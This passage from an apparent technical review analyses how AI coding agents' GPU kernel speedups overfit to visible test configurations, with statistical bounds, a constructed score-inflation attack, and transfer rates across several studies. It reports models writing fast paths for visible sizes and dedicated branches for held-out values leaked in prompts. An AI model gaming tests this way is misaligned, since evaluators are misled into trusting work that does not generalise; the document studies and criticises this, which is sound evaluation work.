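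In principle, one could write out this whole tree before drawing the configurations. Every program in it is therefore independent of the draw, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. The search follows one path through the tree, so if no program in the tree has a badly inflated score, no program in the search does either. Allowing each program a risk of $\beta/2^{k+1}$ keeps the total risk below $\beta$. Setting $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$ equal to that figure and solving for $r$ gives the formula. The argument does not depend on the model's capabilities or intentions. Gallego checked it with the proof assistant Lean, taking Hoeffding's inequality as given.

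For ten rounds, three configurations, one bit per round and 95% confidence, the formula gives

$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{11\times0.693+2.996}{6}}\approx1.33B.$$

No score can be inflated by more than $B$, the whole range, so this certificate would hold for any program and is uninformative. Reducing $r$ to $0.1B$ would require about 530 configurations.

The Metal-Sci harness gives the model much more than one bit per round. Gallego counts each of the three throughput figures as a 64-bit number, which makes 1,920 bits over ten rounds and raises $r$ to about $14.9B$. This overstates the useful information, because most digits in a timing carry none, but even ten bits per figure would give an $r$ of $5.9B$.

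### Could the inflation really be that large?

An upper bound may be far too cautious, so Gallego also proves a lower bound by constructing an attack. Suppose a program can sort configurations into $m$ equally likely groups and can be made faster or slower by an amount $g$ in any group. The attacker pairs the groups. For each pair, it submits a program that is faster by $g$ in the first group and slower by $g$ in the second, and asks whether this program beats a neutral one on the pool. If the pool contains five configurations from the first group and three from the second, the answer is yes.

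After $m/2$ such questions, the attacker knows which group of each pair is more common in the pool. The final program gains $g$ in all of these groups and loses $g$ in the others. Over the whole population the gains and losses cancel, so the program is no better than the neutral one. On the pool, its expected score is too high by at least

$$\frac{g}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}.$$

With 48 configurations, 12 groups and $g$ at its maximum of half the range, six one-bit answers guarantee an expected inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Gallego's simulation gave about 14 points. Since the attack uses $k=m/2$ bits, the inflation grows with $\sqrt{k/N}$, as the upper bound does. No proof could therefore give a bound that grows more slowly for programs of this kind.

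Gallego's theorem proves that some sequence of proposals inflates the score. This is weaker than the claim that gaming is "inevitable", which is how Gallego introduces the theory, because only experiments can show whether a language model will produce such a sequence.

The attack requires programs that can recognise configurations. Gallego considers programs that do this only by naming individual values, as in "if the modulus is 3329". If a program names $L$ values and the likeliest value has probability $\mu$, the expected inflation is at most

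$$2gL\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{N}}.$$

Naming a few values inflates the visible result only slightly when there are very many to choose from. With 2,048 configurations, 128 named values and 100,000 equally likely sizes, the inflation is at most about $0.018g$. In simulation at the same scale, the attack obtained about $0.14g$ when the values came from a short list.

The proof holds only if the named values are fixed before the draw, a condition that Gallego's statement of the theorem omits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that finds the three visible sizes in its prompt. Such a model can name all three, however many sizes there were to draw from, and the inflation is then close to $g$. The theorem also excludes tests on ranges, such as "is the size below 1,000?", which cover many values at once. When Gallego simulated both kinds of test on 25,600 equally likely values, grouping them into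 ranges inflated the score more than 40 times as much as naming them one by one.

### How many configurations would a guarantee need?

These theorems assume configurations drawn at random from a defined population. Metal-Sci uses hand-picked sizes instead, and the population could be defined in several ways, such as every size up to 2,048 or the sizes that users actually run. $1.33B$ is therefore not an estimate of how inflated Metal-Sci's scores are.

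Gallego acknowledges the mismatch and argues that it favours the agent. A model that can read the three sizes in its prompt does not need to infer anything from comparisons, so the inflation can be as large as $B$. This is correct as a worst case, but the attack theorem requires at least four times as many configurations as groups, so it does not formally cover such a small pool.

A held-out size removes the problem of reuse, since no candidate depended on it. It doesn't remove the problem of sample size. Even if the experimenter had drawn it at random, Hoeffding's inequality with $N=1$ gives a margin of

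$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2}}\approx1.22B$$

at 95% confidence, which is again wider than the whole range. The table gives the margin as a multiple of $B$ for randomly drawn configurations. The first column of margins is for a final program scored on fresh configurations, and the other two are for a score that also guided ten rounds of search.

| Configurations | Fresh | Reused, 10 bits of feedback | Reused, 1,920 bits |
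|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.30 | 25.8 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 14.9 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| 150 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| 530 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 67,000 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

With three configurations, the margin is 0.71 before any reuse, so the small pool accounts for more than half of the 1.33. At a target of $0.1B$, each extra bit of feedback requires about 35 more configurations. Ten bits would add about 350, which is tolerable, but two thousand would add about 70,000, which is infeasible.

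Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it allows for results that swing between the two ends of the range. If a program performs much the same everywhere, methods that use the measured variance give smaller margins. But a tester with one configuration cannot measure the variance, and a few similar results do not rule out rare failures. A kernel that gives wrong answers at a tenth of all sizes will pass a test at one random size 90% of the time, and at eight random sizes 43% of the time. The tester needs 29 sizes to bring the kernel's chance of passing below 5%.

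A single held-out size can still refute a claim. For example, one run on a cube of 256 points to a side is enough to disprove that GPT-5.5's Fourier transform is faster than the seed at every size. Gemini's 1.20-fold speedup on the same cube removes one possible objection to its kernel, but doesn't show how the kernel would perform on a cube of 512.

### Why reused benchmarks often remain informative

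Worst-case theory allows for an opponent trying to inflate the score, but ordinary research seems to inflate it much less. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites two earlier findings. When researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, accuracy fell, but the improvements from one model to the next largely carried over. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting to the public leaderboards.

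Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are short. A researcher may look at a benchmark score hundreds of times, but the final result is often a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. If a few words can describe the result, it is one of a limited number of possible results, so the counting argument gives a small margin of error.

The researchers tested this with agents based on Claude Opus, on eight machine-learning tasks that ranged from census data to language modelling. One agent, the explorer, trained models and received their scores on a validation set. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent condensed its strategy into a message of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the reproducer, had only this message and the training data, not the explorer's code or any validation scores. In 38 of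 41 cases, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result or beat it. With an empty message, it reached only the level of the explorer's first attempt.

The formal guarantee from this experiment is weaker than the empirical result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token message still leaves a margin of about 20 percentage points, because the bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The main evidence that the explorer did not overfit is that its scores on a separate holdout stayed close to its validation scores on all eight tasks.

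Their other experiment used a variant of the Ladder to limit the explorer's feedback after each attempt to whether the new model was the best so far. Explorers with this one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those shown full scores on all eight tasks. The strategies they were choosing between evidently differed enough for a yes or no to suffice.

This design gives a useful guarantee for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt counts as an improvement and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, so there are $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, possible histories by the seventh improvement. With 5,000 examples, the margin is then 4.7 percentage points, and a sharper inequality for classification tasks reduces it by up to half. The observed gaps between validation and holdout scores ranged from 0 to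 1.9 points. With three examples, the same formula gives a margin of 1.9 times the entire range of possible scores.

The researchers also made the agents overfit on purpose, by giving them the validation examples themselves and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token messages, which are too short to carry thousands of memorised answers, failed to match the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

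A short message can easily carry three input sizes. "Write fast routines for 32, 64 and 128" takes about a dozen tokens, and a reproducer given that message could probably recreate both the visible gain of GPT-5.5's Fourier transform and its weakness at 256. A short message protects a benchmark when the test set contains far more information than the message does. The same is true of coarse feedback. A single bit per round would make it harder for an agent to memorise 5,000 labels, but a kernel-writing agent that knows the visible sizes can specialise to them and needs only that bit to learn that the specialisation worked.

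Reusing a test set therefore does little harm when the set is large, the program under test cannot detect which cases belong to it, and real improvements are large compared with the noise. Kernel searches often produce improvements that large, but they use a small test set whose cases the program can detect.

Even with ordinary test data, the harm is not always small. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven published collections of searches over the settings of learning algorithms. Like the Metal-Sci loop, these searches keep whichever version has the best visible score. Schneider and colleagues separate two effects. An inflated score does no damage if the search still picks the best candidate, so they ask whether it replaced a good incumbent with a worse one. Their measure, relative overtuning, is

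$$\frac{\text{test error of the final choice}-\text{lowest test error of any incumbent}}{\text{test error of the first choice}-\text{lowest test error of any incumbent}}.$$

If successive incumbents have test errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.24, the search has lost 0.04 of a possible gain of 0.10, so the measure is 0.4. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first.

About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and about 10% had an overtuning value above 1. These shares exclude the nearly two-fifths of searches in which tuning hardly improved the test error. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% ended worse than they began. In the collection that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect eventually levelled off. The odds were about half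 as high with 5,000 observations as with 500.

More data helps there because the misleading part of the score is largely sampling noise. More timings at the visible sizes would not help in the same way, because kernel timings contain little noise. In Gallego's suites, repeated measurements differed by less than 1% on tasks limited by arithmetic.

The damage can still take the form that Schneider and colleagues describe. For three searches, Gallego later ran each successive incumbent on the held-out configuration. The visible and held-out scores rose together until the model introduced code that favoured the visible configurations. The visible score then kept rising, while the held-out result fell below the seed's or became incorrect. Gallego picked these three searches as illustrations, so they do not show how common the pattern is. In each of them, the loop had already found a better general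 program and discarded it. An experimenter could recover that program by choosing the incumbent with the best held-out score, but would then need a new held-out configuration to test it, because the original had been used to make the choice.

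## How often do gains survive on unseen configurations?

In Gallego's two suites, Metal-Sci and Metal-ZK, 37 of the 53 wins transferred to the held-out configuration and 16 (30%) did not. The wins come from 65 searches by three models on 22 tasks. The other 12 searches gained less than 5% on the visible configurations, so they do not count as wins and are excluded from the 30%. Each win was judged on a single held-out configuration that Gallego chose.

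Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 44% for the failure rate. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because up to three wins come from the same task and so share a seed program and a held-out configuration. Of the 21 tasks with any wins, 13 had at least one failure. Six of Opus 4.7's 19 wins failed to transfer, as did 4 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 17 and 6 of GPT-5.5's 17. These numbers are too small to rank the models.

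The 30% failure rate also includes tests that changed something other than size. Every Metal-Sci task withholds a size, but only one of the twelve Metal-ZK tasks changes the size alone. The others change something else, such as the prime, the hash function or the distribution of the data. When only the size was new, 8 of 22 wins failed (36%), compared with 8 of 31 (26%) for the other changes. The difference may well be chance, but nothing in these results suggests that a new size is an easier test than the other changes.

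### What went wrong in the 16 failures

Gallego's classification of the failures, by suite, is as follows.

| Reason for the failure | Metal-Sci | Metal-ZK | Held-out speed relative to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path for visible configurations, neglected path for the rest | 3 | 6 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Error in code that never ran during the search | 1 | 1 | wrong answers |
| Strategy that suits only the visible data or sizes | 2 | 1 | 0.94 to 1.02 |
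| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 1 | 1 | 1.00 to 1.01 |

Hardware limits explain the two cases in the last row, so they do not count against the kernels. In one, Opus made the sound-wave simulation 1.26 times as fast on the visible cubes, but the gain came from the smallest. At the held-out size the seed already ran at 97% of the roofline, so no kernel could have beaten it by 5%. In the other, Gemini sped up a number-theoretic transform, the integer counterpart of a Fourier transform, by a factor of 1.40. That gain came from small inputs, where arithmetic limits speed. The held-out input has about a million points, and main memory limits speed at that size, so all three models' kernels ran about as fast as the seed.

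The classification is less certain than the measurements. The second grader agreed with the first on 12 of the 16 failures. It moved two of the other four from the first row to the third, and two from the third row to the harmless group, which would then have four cases instead of two.

Three Metal-ZK task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake, and four wins contained a code branch written for that configuration. Gallego counts these four as transfers, although they show only that the model read the description. On the same timings, counting them as failures raises the failure rate to 38%, while leaving out every case that the second grader considered harmless lowers it to 23%.

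Most of the failures were mild. Eight kernels were 3 to 12% slower than the seed, and four ran at roughly its speed. Of the other four, two gave wrong answers and two ran at 0.23 and 0.34 times the seed's speed. So a user who adopted all 53 winning kernels would have been much worse off with four of them on the held-out configuration.

The transfers vary just as much. Opus's kernel for the table-lookup proof was 44 times as fast as the seed on the visible configurations and 4.8 times as fast on the held-out one. It counts as a transfer, although nearly nine-tenths of the speedup was gone. The share of wins that "survive" therefore depends heavily on the requirement:

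| Requirement on the held-out configuration | Wins that meet it | Share of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 | 96% |
| Correct and no slower than the seed | 41 | 77% |
| Correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed (a transfer) | 37 | 70% |
| A transfer that keeps at least half of the visible speedup | 33 | 62% |
| A transfer that keeps all of the visible speedup | 17 | 32% |

### Would the same searches fail again?

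Each model searched each task only once, so luck could have decided some of the results. Gallego repeated three of Opus's Metal-ZK searches. The sumcheck search failed again, and the GF(2^128) search found no win this time. In the hash-chain search, the kernel transferred again, with a 17.6x speedup on both the visible and the held-out configurations.

Gallego concludes from this that the gap between visible and held-out performance comes from the task and the selection pressure, not from one lucky search. That is a strong conclusion to base on the sumcheck repeat, the only one of the three to show a gap both times.

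Results were less stable in another of his experiments. To measure the effect of the leaked names, he reran all three models on the three affected tasks, once with the original descriptions and once with the names removed. All nine model-task pairs had transferred in the main study. In the rerun with the original descriptions, two of the nine failed to transfer, both on a transform from the Kyber encryption standard. Opus's earlier kernel had been 2.21 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration, but its new one gave wrong answers. Gemini's speed fell from 3.96 times the seed's to 0.54 times.

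With the names removed, eight of the nine transferred, so the leak did not raise the overall rate in this small sample. It did matter for GPT-5.5's Kyber kernel, which ran at 2.31 times the seed's speed when the description named the held-out prime and 0.68 times when it did not.

Across the three repeats and the nine reruns under the original descriptions, nine of twelve searches ended with the same verdict as before. Gallego did not pick the twelve at random, so this fraction is not an estimate of reliability. Still, it suggests that one search is weak evidence of how a given model handles a given task. The overall rate is more reliable because lucky and unlucky searches partly cancel out.

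All of the searches ran on one type of chip, the M1 Pro. Other GPUs have different amounts of cache and register space, so different kernels might slow down at the held-out size on those chips. Gallego presents the work as evidence that these failures exist and of how they arise, not as a full comparison of models.

### Correctness on 196 tasks for AMD chips

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on AMD's MI300X, run in April 2026. The test covered eight pairings of agent and model on 196 tasks, three times each. The agents were commercial coding tools (Cursor Agent, Claude Code and Codex), and the models included Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

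In 148 of the tasks, the agent has to speed up an existing kernel in Triton, a language in which the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data. In another 24, it starts from a kernel in HIP, AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA. In the remaining 24, it receives PyTorch code and has to write a HIP kernel from scratch.

The agent has up to an hour and is told to produce at most three versions. Unlike the models in Gallego's loop, it can open the files, run the task's own tests and take timings at any time. Younesian and colleagues' worked example, a normalisation kernel, is a typical task with five visible shapes, from 32 × 128 to 512 × 4,096.

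After the agent finishes, the evaluator runs both its program and the original on eight new configurations that a language model generated for that task. The main measure, conditional correctness, is the share of tasks where the agent's program works on the new configurations, counting only tasks where the original program works on them too. Agents therefore aren't penalised for shapes that the original never supported.

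| Task | Number of tasks | Highest mean speedup on visible shapes | Conditional correctness, lowest to highest pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a HIP kernel | 24 | 6.69× | 93.6% to 100% |
| Improve a Triton kernel | 148 | 2.13× | 90.9% to 99.4% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch code | 24 | 6.89× | 59.7% to 90.3% |

Some failures came from limits the agent had written into the code. Opus 4.7, working from PyTorch code in Cursor Agent, produced a kernel for a feed-forward network that was 9.6 times as fast as the baseline. The kernel reserved memory for 32 rows, but one of the new configurations had 64, so it stopped with an error. That failure is easier to notice than the wrong samples from Opus's Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kernel.

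Where both programs were correct, the speedups largely carried over to the new configurations on average. For Triton, each pairing's mean speedup on the new configurations was within 10% of its mean on the visible ones. For HIP kernels, some pairings did up to 23% better on the new configurations.

These averages exclude every program that failed, and a few very large gains dominate them. With Claude Code and Opus 4.6, for example, the mean speedup on HIP kernels was 6.69, but a quarter of the tasks gained 18% or less while a tenth ran about 20 times as fast or more. The mean could therefore stay about the same even if many of the small gains disappeared. Younesian and colleagues do not report how many individual speedups were lost, so their study has no figure comparable to Gallego's 30%.

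Younesian and colleagues credit the Triton results to the language's block structure, which they believe keeps optimisations general. But many of the Triton programs had gained very little speed, and an agent that barely improves a kernel may also have changed little that could break. Cursor Agent with GPT-5.3-Codex had the best conditional correctness, 99.4%, and it sped up three-quarters of its Triton kernels by 3% or less.

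The lowest figure for kernels written from PyTorch, 59.7%, probably overstates the effect of new shapes. It appears to come from Cursor Agent with GPT-5.4, which failed 8 to 11 of its 24 tasks in each run. About seven of its kernels per run did not compile, even for the visible shapes. Conditional correctness requires only that the original program works, so these kernels would count as failures on unseen configurations. If the figure does include them, new shapes caused only about one to four failures per run.

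This does not explain the whole result. Six of the other pairings compiled at least 95% of their kernels from PyTorch, but none of the six exceeded 90.3% conditional correctness, so new shapes must have broken some of their kernels.

### Does working code protect the result?

The two HIP categories use the same 24 operations, agents and chip, and differ mainly in whether the agent starts with a working kernel. Agents kept at least 93.6% conditional correctness when they started with one, but reached at most 90.3% when they wrote the kernel themselves.

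A plausible reason is that a working kernel already handles inputs of different sizes. It sets its loop limits and allocates memory according to the input size, and it checks that each element is within bounds. An agent that changes how the kernel loads data may leave this code intact. An agent that starts from PyTorch code has to write this handling itself, and its choices are tested only on the visible shapes. For example, a kernel with a fixed limit of 32 rows passes if no visible shape has more than 32.

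Younesian and colleagues give much the same explanation, but their comparison does not isolate it from other differences between the categories. Almost all the kernels that failed to compile were in the PyTorch category. The original PyTorch programs also accept a very wide range of shapes, so the condition on the original probably excludes fewer difficult shapes than it does for a hand-sized HIP kernel. This stricter test for PyTorch may account for part of the gap between the categories.

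All of Gallego's searches started from a working general kernel, but 30% of the wins still failed, some because the model had replaced the kernel's general code. A general starting kernel helps only where the agent keeps its code, and longer searches give the agent more chances to replace it. Most of Gallego's searches ran for ten rounds or more, whereas Younesian and colleagues asked for at most three versions.

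The two studies agree fairly well if only correctness is counted. In Gallego's suites, 96% of the wins gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, which is within the ranges Younesian and colleagues found for both kinds of task with a working kernel. Gallego's higher failure rate comes almost entirely from kernels that were still correct but had lost their speed advantage.

### One attention kernel on 80 configurations

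In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested far fewer programs on far more configurations. They let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work for seven days on a kernel for multi-head attention, the standard form of attention in language models. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. It then spent about 30 minutes adapting the result to grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some data between parts of the calculation.

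The search used eight visible configurations. The agent measured four combinations of batch size and sequence length, each with and without a causal mask, which stops a token from using later tokens. Each combination had 32,768 tokens in total: eight sequences of 4,096 tokens, four of 8,192, two of 16,384 or one of 32,768.

For the wider test, Chen and colleagues combined five batch sizes from 1 to 16 with eight sequence lengths from 1,024 to 131,072, again with and without the mask. They compared the kernels with two expert-written alternatives, NVIDIA's cuDNN library and FlashAttention-4.

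| Kernel | Compared with | Faster on | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | cuDNN | 68 of 80 | 9.97% |
| Multi-head attention | FlashAttention-4 | 74 of 80 | 3.03% |
| Grouped-query attention | cuDNN | 75 of 80 | 7.07% |
| Grouped-query attention | FlashAttention-4 | 68 of 80 | 2.45% |

The 80 configurations include all eight visible ones, so only 72 are new for multi-head attention. Even if the kernel won on all eight visible configurations, it beat cuDNN on at least 60 of the 72 new ones (83%) and FlashAttention-4 on at least 66 (92%). Its advantage did not depend on the exact batch sizes and lengths used in the search.

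The kernel beat cuDNN by at most 3.5% on the visible configurations, but by nearly 10% on average over the full grid. The largest gains came at lengths of 65,536 and above with batches of four or more, where they averaged 21 to 24%. In the same cases, its average gain over FlashAttention-4 was only 1 to 3%. The large gain over cuDNN is therefore probably due more to cuDNN performing poorly on long inputs than to the new kernel performing well. A comparison with the seed program would have separated these two effects.

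This test counts a gain of any size as a win, whereas Gallego's suites require 5% for a transfer, so an average gain of 2 or 3% would fall short there. Every batch size and sequence length in the grid is also a power of two, and the head dimension (the length of the vectors that attention compares) is always 128. Slowing down badly on a sequence of 5,000 tokens would therefore not have lowered a kernel's score.

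Chen and colleagues also present the move to grouped-query attention as evidence that the optimisations are general. It is good evidence that the agent could reuse its ideas. But because the agent edited the kernel for the new task, the result does not show how the original kernel would have performed on that task without changes.

### Why the rates do not combine

These studies don't support a single survival rate because they count different things. Gallego counts winning searches, Younesian and colleagues count tasks, and Chen and colleagues count configurations for a single finished kernel. Adding Gallego's 37 of 53 to Chen and colleagues' 68 of 80 wins over cuDNN would give a survival rate of 79%, but 80 of the 133 cases would be the same program run on different configurations.

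The tests also differed in difficulty. Gallego chose many of his held-out configurations to expose a suspected weakness. Younesian and colleagues mixed realistic shapes with deliberately awkward ones, and the attention kernels were tested only on a regular grid. A lower rate in one study may therefore reflect worse programs or a harder test. Running all of the programs on the same configurations, with the same requirements, would show which, but the benchmarks use different tasks on different hardware.

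The rates also describe models that newer ones have since replaced. Younesian and colleagues published another comparison in July 2026, but its 44 tasks were tested with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Composer 2, so it does not show how later models perform. Repeating the test has become easier. According to AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes*, version 0.2.0 of the benchmark includes evaluation on unseen shapes. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* gives the commands for generating new shapes and running them on kernels from a completed experiment.

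It is hard to predict how a more capable model would change these rates. It should make fewer mistakes like Gemini's wrong constant in code that it cannot test, but it may also find more ways to gain speed by specialising, which the search would reward.

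## Which configurations should be withheld, and how are they kept unseen?

A held-out configuration exposes a faulty assumption only if the assumption is false there. A kernel that works only on widths divisible by 64 will pass at 192 and fail at 193. The experimenter therefore has to decide which configurations to hold out, how many, and how to stop the agent from learning or guessing them.

### Inside the visible range or beyond it

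Nine of the ten held-out sizes in Metal-Sci lie between the smallest and largest visible sizes. The five tasks not listed earlier are all of this kind:

| Task | Visible sizes | Held-out size |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow on a square grid | 64², 128², 256² | 192² |
| Magnet on a square grid | 256², 1024², 2048² | 1536² |
| Forces among *N* atoms | about 1,700, 4,100 and 10,600 | 2,744 |
| Plasma equilibrium on a square grid | 65², 257², 513² | 129² |
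| Scaled addition of two long vectors | 1, 16 and 64 million | 4 million |

If a withheld size is inside the searched range, the experimenter has measurements on both sides of it. If a kernel is fast at 128 and 256 but slow at 192, the cause is more likely to be the code than the hardware, because the grid needs no more memory at 192 than at 256.

A withheld size above the visible range tests whether the program works on larger inputs. Its tables, buffers and loop limits may be just large enough for the largest visible input. The table of weights in GPT-5.5's Fourier transform, for example, covered lines of up to 128 points, and no size inside the range could have exposed that limit. Gallego also had no unused size inside the range for this task, because the cube's side must be a power of two and the visible sizes, 32, 64 and 128, are consecutive powers.

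The disadvantage is that the hardware may behave differently at the withheld sizes. At the held-out length of Metal-ZK's number-theoretic transform, for example, main memory limited performance so much that no kernel could show a gain.

None of the held-out sizes in Metal-Sci is smaller than the smallest visible size, so the suite does not test whether a kernel still works when the input is too small to occupy all the threads in a group.

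### Why 192 and 1,536 were useful

The grids in the fluid and magnet tasks wrap round, so a cell at the right-hand edge has a neighbour at the left-hand edge. A kernel can find that neighbour by dividing by the width and taking the remainder. If the width is a power of two, a single bitwise operation gives the same answer faster, which makes a special code path for such widths attractive.

GPT-5.5's kernels for both tasks had fast paths for power-of-two widths. The held-out widths, 192 and 1,536, did not match these paths because each is three times a power of two. Gallego concludes that the two sizes exposed the kernels only because they are not powers of two, and advises choosing held-out sizes off the "natural grid" of likely values.

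The advice is sound, but the magnet kernel is weak evidence for it. In Gallego's list of failures, that kernel checks for widths of 256, 1,024 and 2,048, which are exactly the visible ones. A held-out width of 512 would not have matched any of those branches either. GPT-5.5's sampler is a better example, because the model had written a separate copy for the held-out dimension, 24.

Several other held-out sizes in Metal-Sci would be just as easy to guess. The plasma grids are 65, 257 and 513 cells wide, which are all powers of two plus one, and the held-out width of 129 fills the gap in that series. In the gravity task, the held-out size of 512 is the only power of two missing between 256 and 2,048. A kernel with a separate case for every size in the series would pass these tests without being general.

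A size that is not a power of two can still divide evenly into the blocks a kernel processes. The held-out widths 192, 768 and 1,536 are all multiples of 64, so a kernel that handles 64 columns at a time and omits the check for leftover columns would pass at all three.

### Changing several things at once

One held-out configuration can test several assumptions together. In one Metal-ZK task, the kernel builds a Merkle tree by hashing data in small groups, then hashing the results in groups, until one value remains. The visible configurations use groups of two, while the held-out one uses groups of four and starts with 2¹⁹ items. Since 2¹⁹ is not a power of four, only two values are left at the top of the tree, and the kernel has to fill the other two places with zeros. One run therefore tests the group size, the constants that go with it, and the padding.

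If such a run fails, however, the experimenter cannot tell which change caused the failure, so Gallego had to time the two primes separately after the repeated sumcheck search.

Younesian and colleagues spread the changes over eight held-out configurations per task in AgentKernelArena. These cover six categories:

| Category | Rule or example | An assumption it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A batch of one, or a dimension equal to the tile size | Every loop has several items to process |
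| Larger | At least 2 to 4 times the main dimension | A buffer is always big enough |
| Smaller | A main dimension reduced 2 to 4 times or more | There is work for every thread |
| Awkward alignment | Dimensions such as 37, 131 and 4,003 | Tiles fit the input exactly |
| Lopsided shape | 1 × 65,536 | Both dimensions are reasonably large |
| Production shape | Shapes from real transformer workloads | The visible shapes resemble real use |

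A language model chooses the configurations after reading the original kernel and its tests. It can therefore choose sizes that test that kernel's tile size and limits, but the optimised program may have different ones. If an agent changes the tile size from 64 to 128, an input of size 64 no longer falls on a tile boundary.

### How many configurations are enough?

Suppose a program fails on a share $q$ of the eligible configurations, meaning those on which it is supposed to work. If the experimenter draws $n$ of them independently at random, the probability that at least one exposes the failure is

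$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

At $q=0.3$, one draw catches the program 30% of the time and eight catch it 94%. Rarer failures take many more draws to catch.

| Share of configurations that fail | 1 draw | 3 draws | 8 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 94% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 57% | 29 |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 299 |

Here $q$ describes a single program, whereas the 30% of wins that failed to transfer in Gallego's suites is a share of programs, each tested on one configuration.

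Some failures in those suites were very broad. Opus 4.7's sampler treats every dimension other than 8 and 16 as 32, so it is wrong for 29 of the 32 dimensions from 1 to 32. A single held-out size drawn at random from that range would catch the error 91% of the time. But a single held-out size will usually miss a defect that affects one size in a hundred, so Gallego's results are weak evidence of how common narrow defects are.

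The formula also assumes that configurations are drawn at random from the whole population. The lengths in Chen and colleagues' attention test are all powers of two, so eighty more configurations like those would provide no information about other lengths.

When the experimenter suspects a particular weakness, choosing sizes deliberately can work better than drawing them at random. Imagine a kernel with tiles 64 columns wide that fails only when exactly one column is left over. It would fail at about one width in 64, so it would pass eight random tests 88% of the time. A single run at width 129 would expose the problem. A sensible withheld set therefore combines random draws with a few sizes aimed at known weak points.

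According to Gallego, testing one held-out size takes seconds of GPU time, which is small compared with a search of ten or more rounds. Deciding which configurations are eligible is harder than running the tests, because $q$ depends on that choice. A kernel that fails on every odd width has a $q$ of about one half if all widths count equally, but close to zero if the population consists of the widths in common use.

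### What happened when the prompt named the held-out case

An agent that never receives a held-out measurement can still write code for the held-out configuration if it knows what that configuration is. Three of the twelve Metal-ZK task descriptions revealed held-out details by mistake. The description of the hashing task identified the held-out case as SHAKE128 and listed its settings. The one for the task based on the Kyber encryption standard gave 3329 and 8380417 as the possible values of the modulus, the number the kernel divides by to take remainders, and only 3329 was visible. The third, for a task that applies a hash function repeatedly, gave the held-out output length of 32 bytes.

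The models used this information. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hashing kernel had a branch that checked for SHAKE128's exact settings. GPT-5.5's Kyber kernel had a specialised routine for each modulus. Both kernels passed the held-out test by running code written for the test case.

There may have been a fourth disclosure. Gallego counts a description as a leak if it lists the held-out value among a few permitted ones, as the Kyber description does. He also mentions that Opus wrote code for all the "announced" state widths of another hash function (2, 3 and 4). The held-out width was 4, so this task seems to meet his definition too.

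The table gives the full results of Gallego's reruns of the three acknowledged tasks, with and without the leaked names. Each figure is the final kernel's speed on the held-out configuration relative to the seed's, and "branch" marks kernels with a dedicated path for that configuration.

| Task | Model | Configuration named | Name removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Opus 4.7 | 14.0× | 16.0× |
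| Hashing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.3×, branch | 11.0× |
| Hashing | GPT-5.5 | 10.5×, branch | 10.5× |
| Kyber | Opus 4.7 | wrong answers | 2.29× |
| Kyber | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54× | 2.17× |
| Kyber | GPT-5.5 | 2.31×, branch | 0.68× |
| Repeated hashing | Opus 4.7 | 17.4× | 16.8× |
| Repeated hashing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3×, branch | 20.3× |
| Repeated hashing | GPT-5.5 | 20.9× | 20.8×, branch |

Four kernels had a dedicated branch for the configuration when the description named it, and none of them did when it was not named. This made little difference to speed in the two hashing tasks. SHA3-256 and SHAKE128 share a core computation, so a kernel that speeds it up is fast for both.

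Changing the Kyber modulus changes the arithmetic itself. GPT-5.5 wrote code for both moduli when the prompt included them. When the second was removed from the prompt, the model tuned its kernel for 3329 alone, and the held-out result fell from 2.31 to 0.68. Gallego regards this as causal evidence that leaking the second modulus had hidden a failure to generalise.

The speeds alone do not establish that, because each condition had only one search per model. On the same task, Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29 and Gemini from 0.54 to 2.17 when the name was removed. Hiding the modulus is unlikely to have helped them, so changes this large can probably arise from chance differences between searches. The code is better evidence, because GPT-5.5 wrote a routine for the second Kyber modulus only when the prompt contained that number.

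### Values that a model can guess

The last row of the table shows the limit of this remedy. With the output length removed from the description, GPT-5.5 still wrote a code path for 32 bytes, among several other lengths. That length is standard in SPHINCS+, the published signature scheme the task is modelled on. The kernel was fast at every length it covered, so this did no harm here, but the held-out test on this task no longer showed how the kernel would handle a length it had no path written for.

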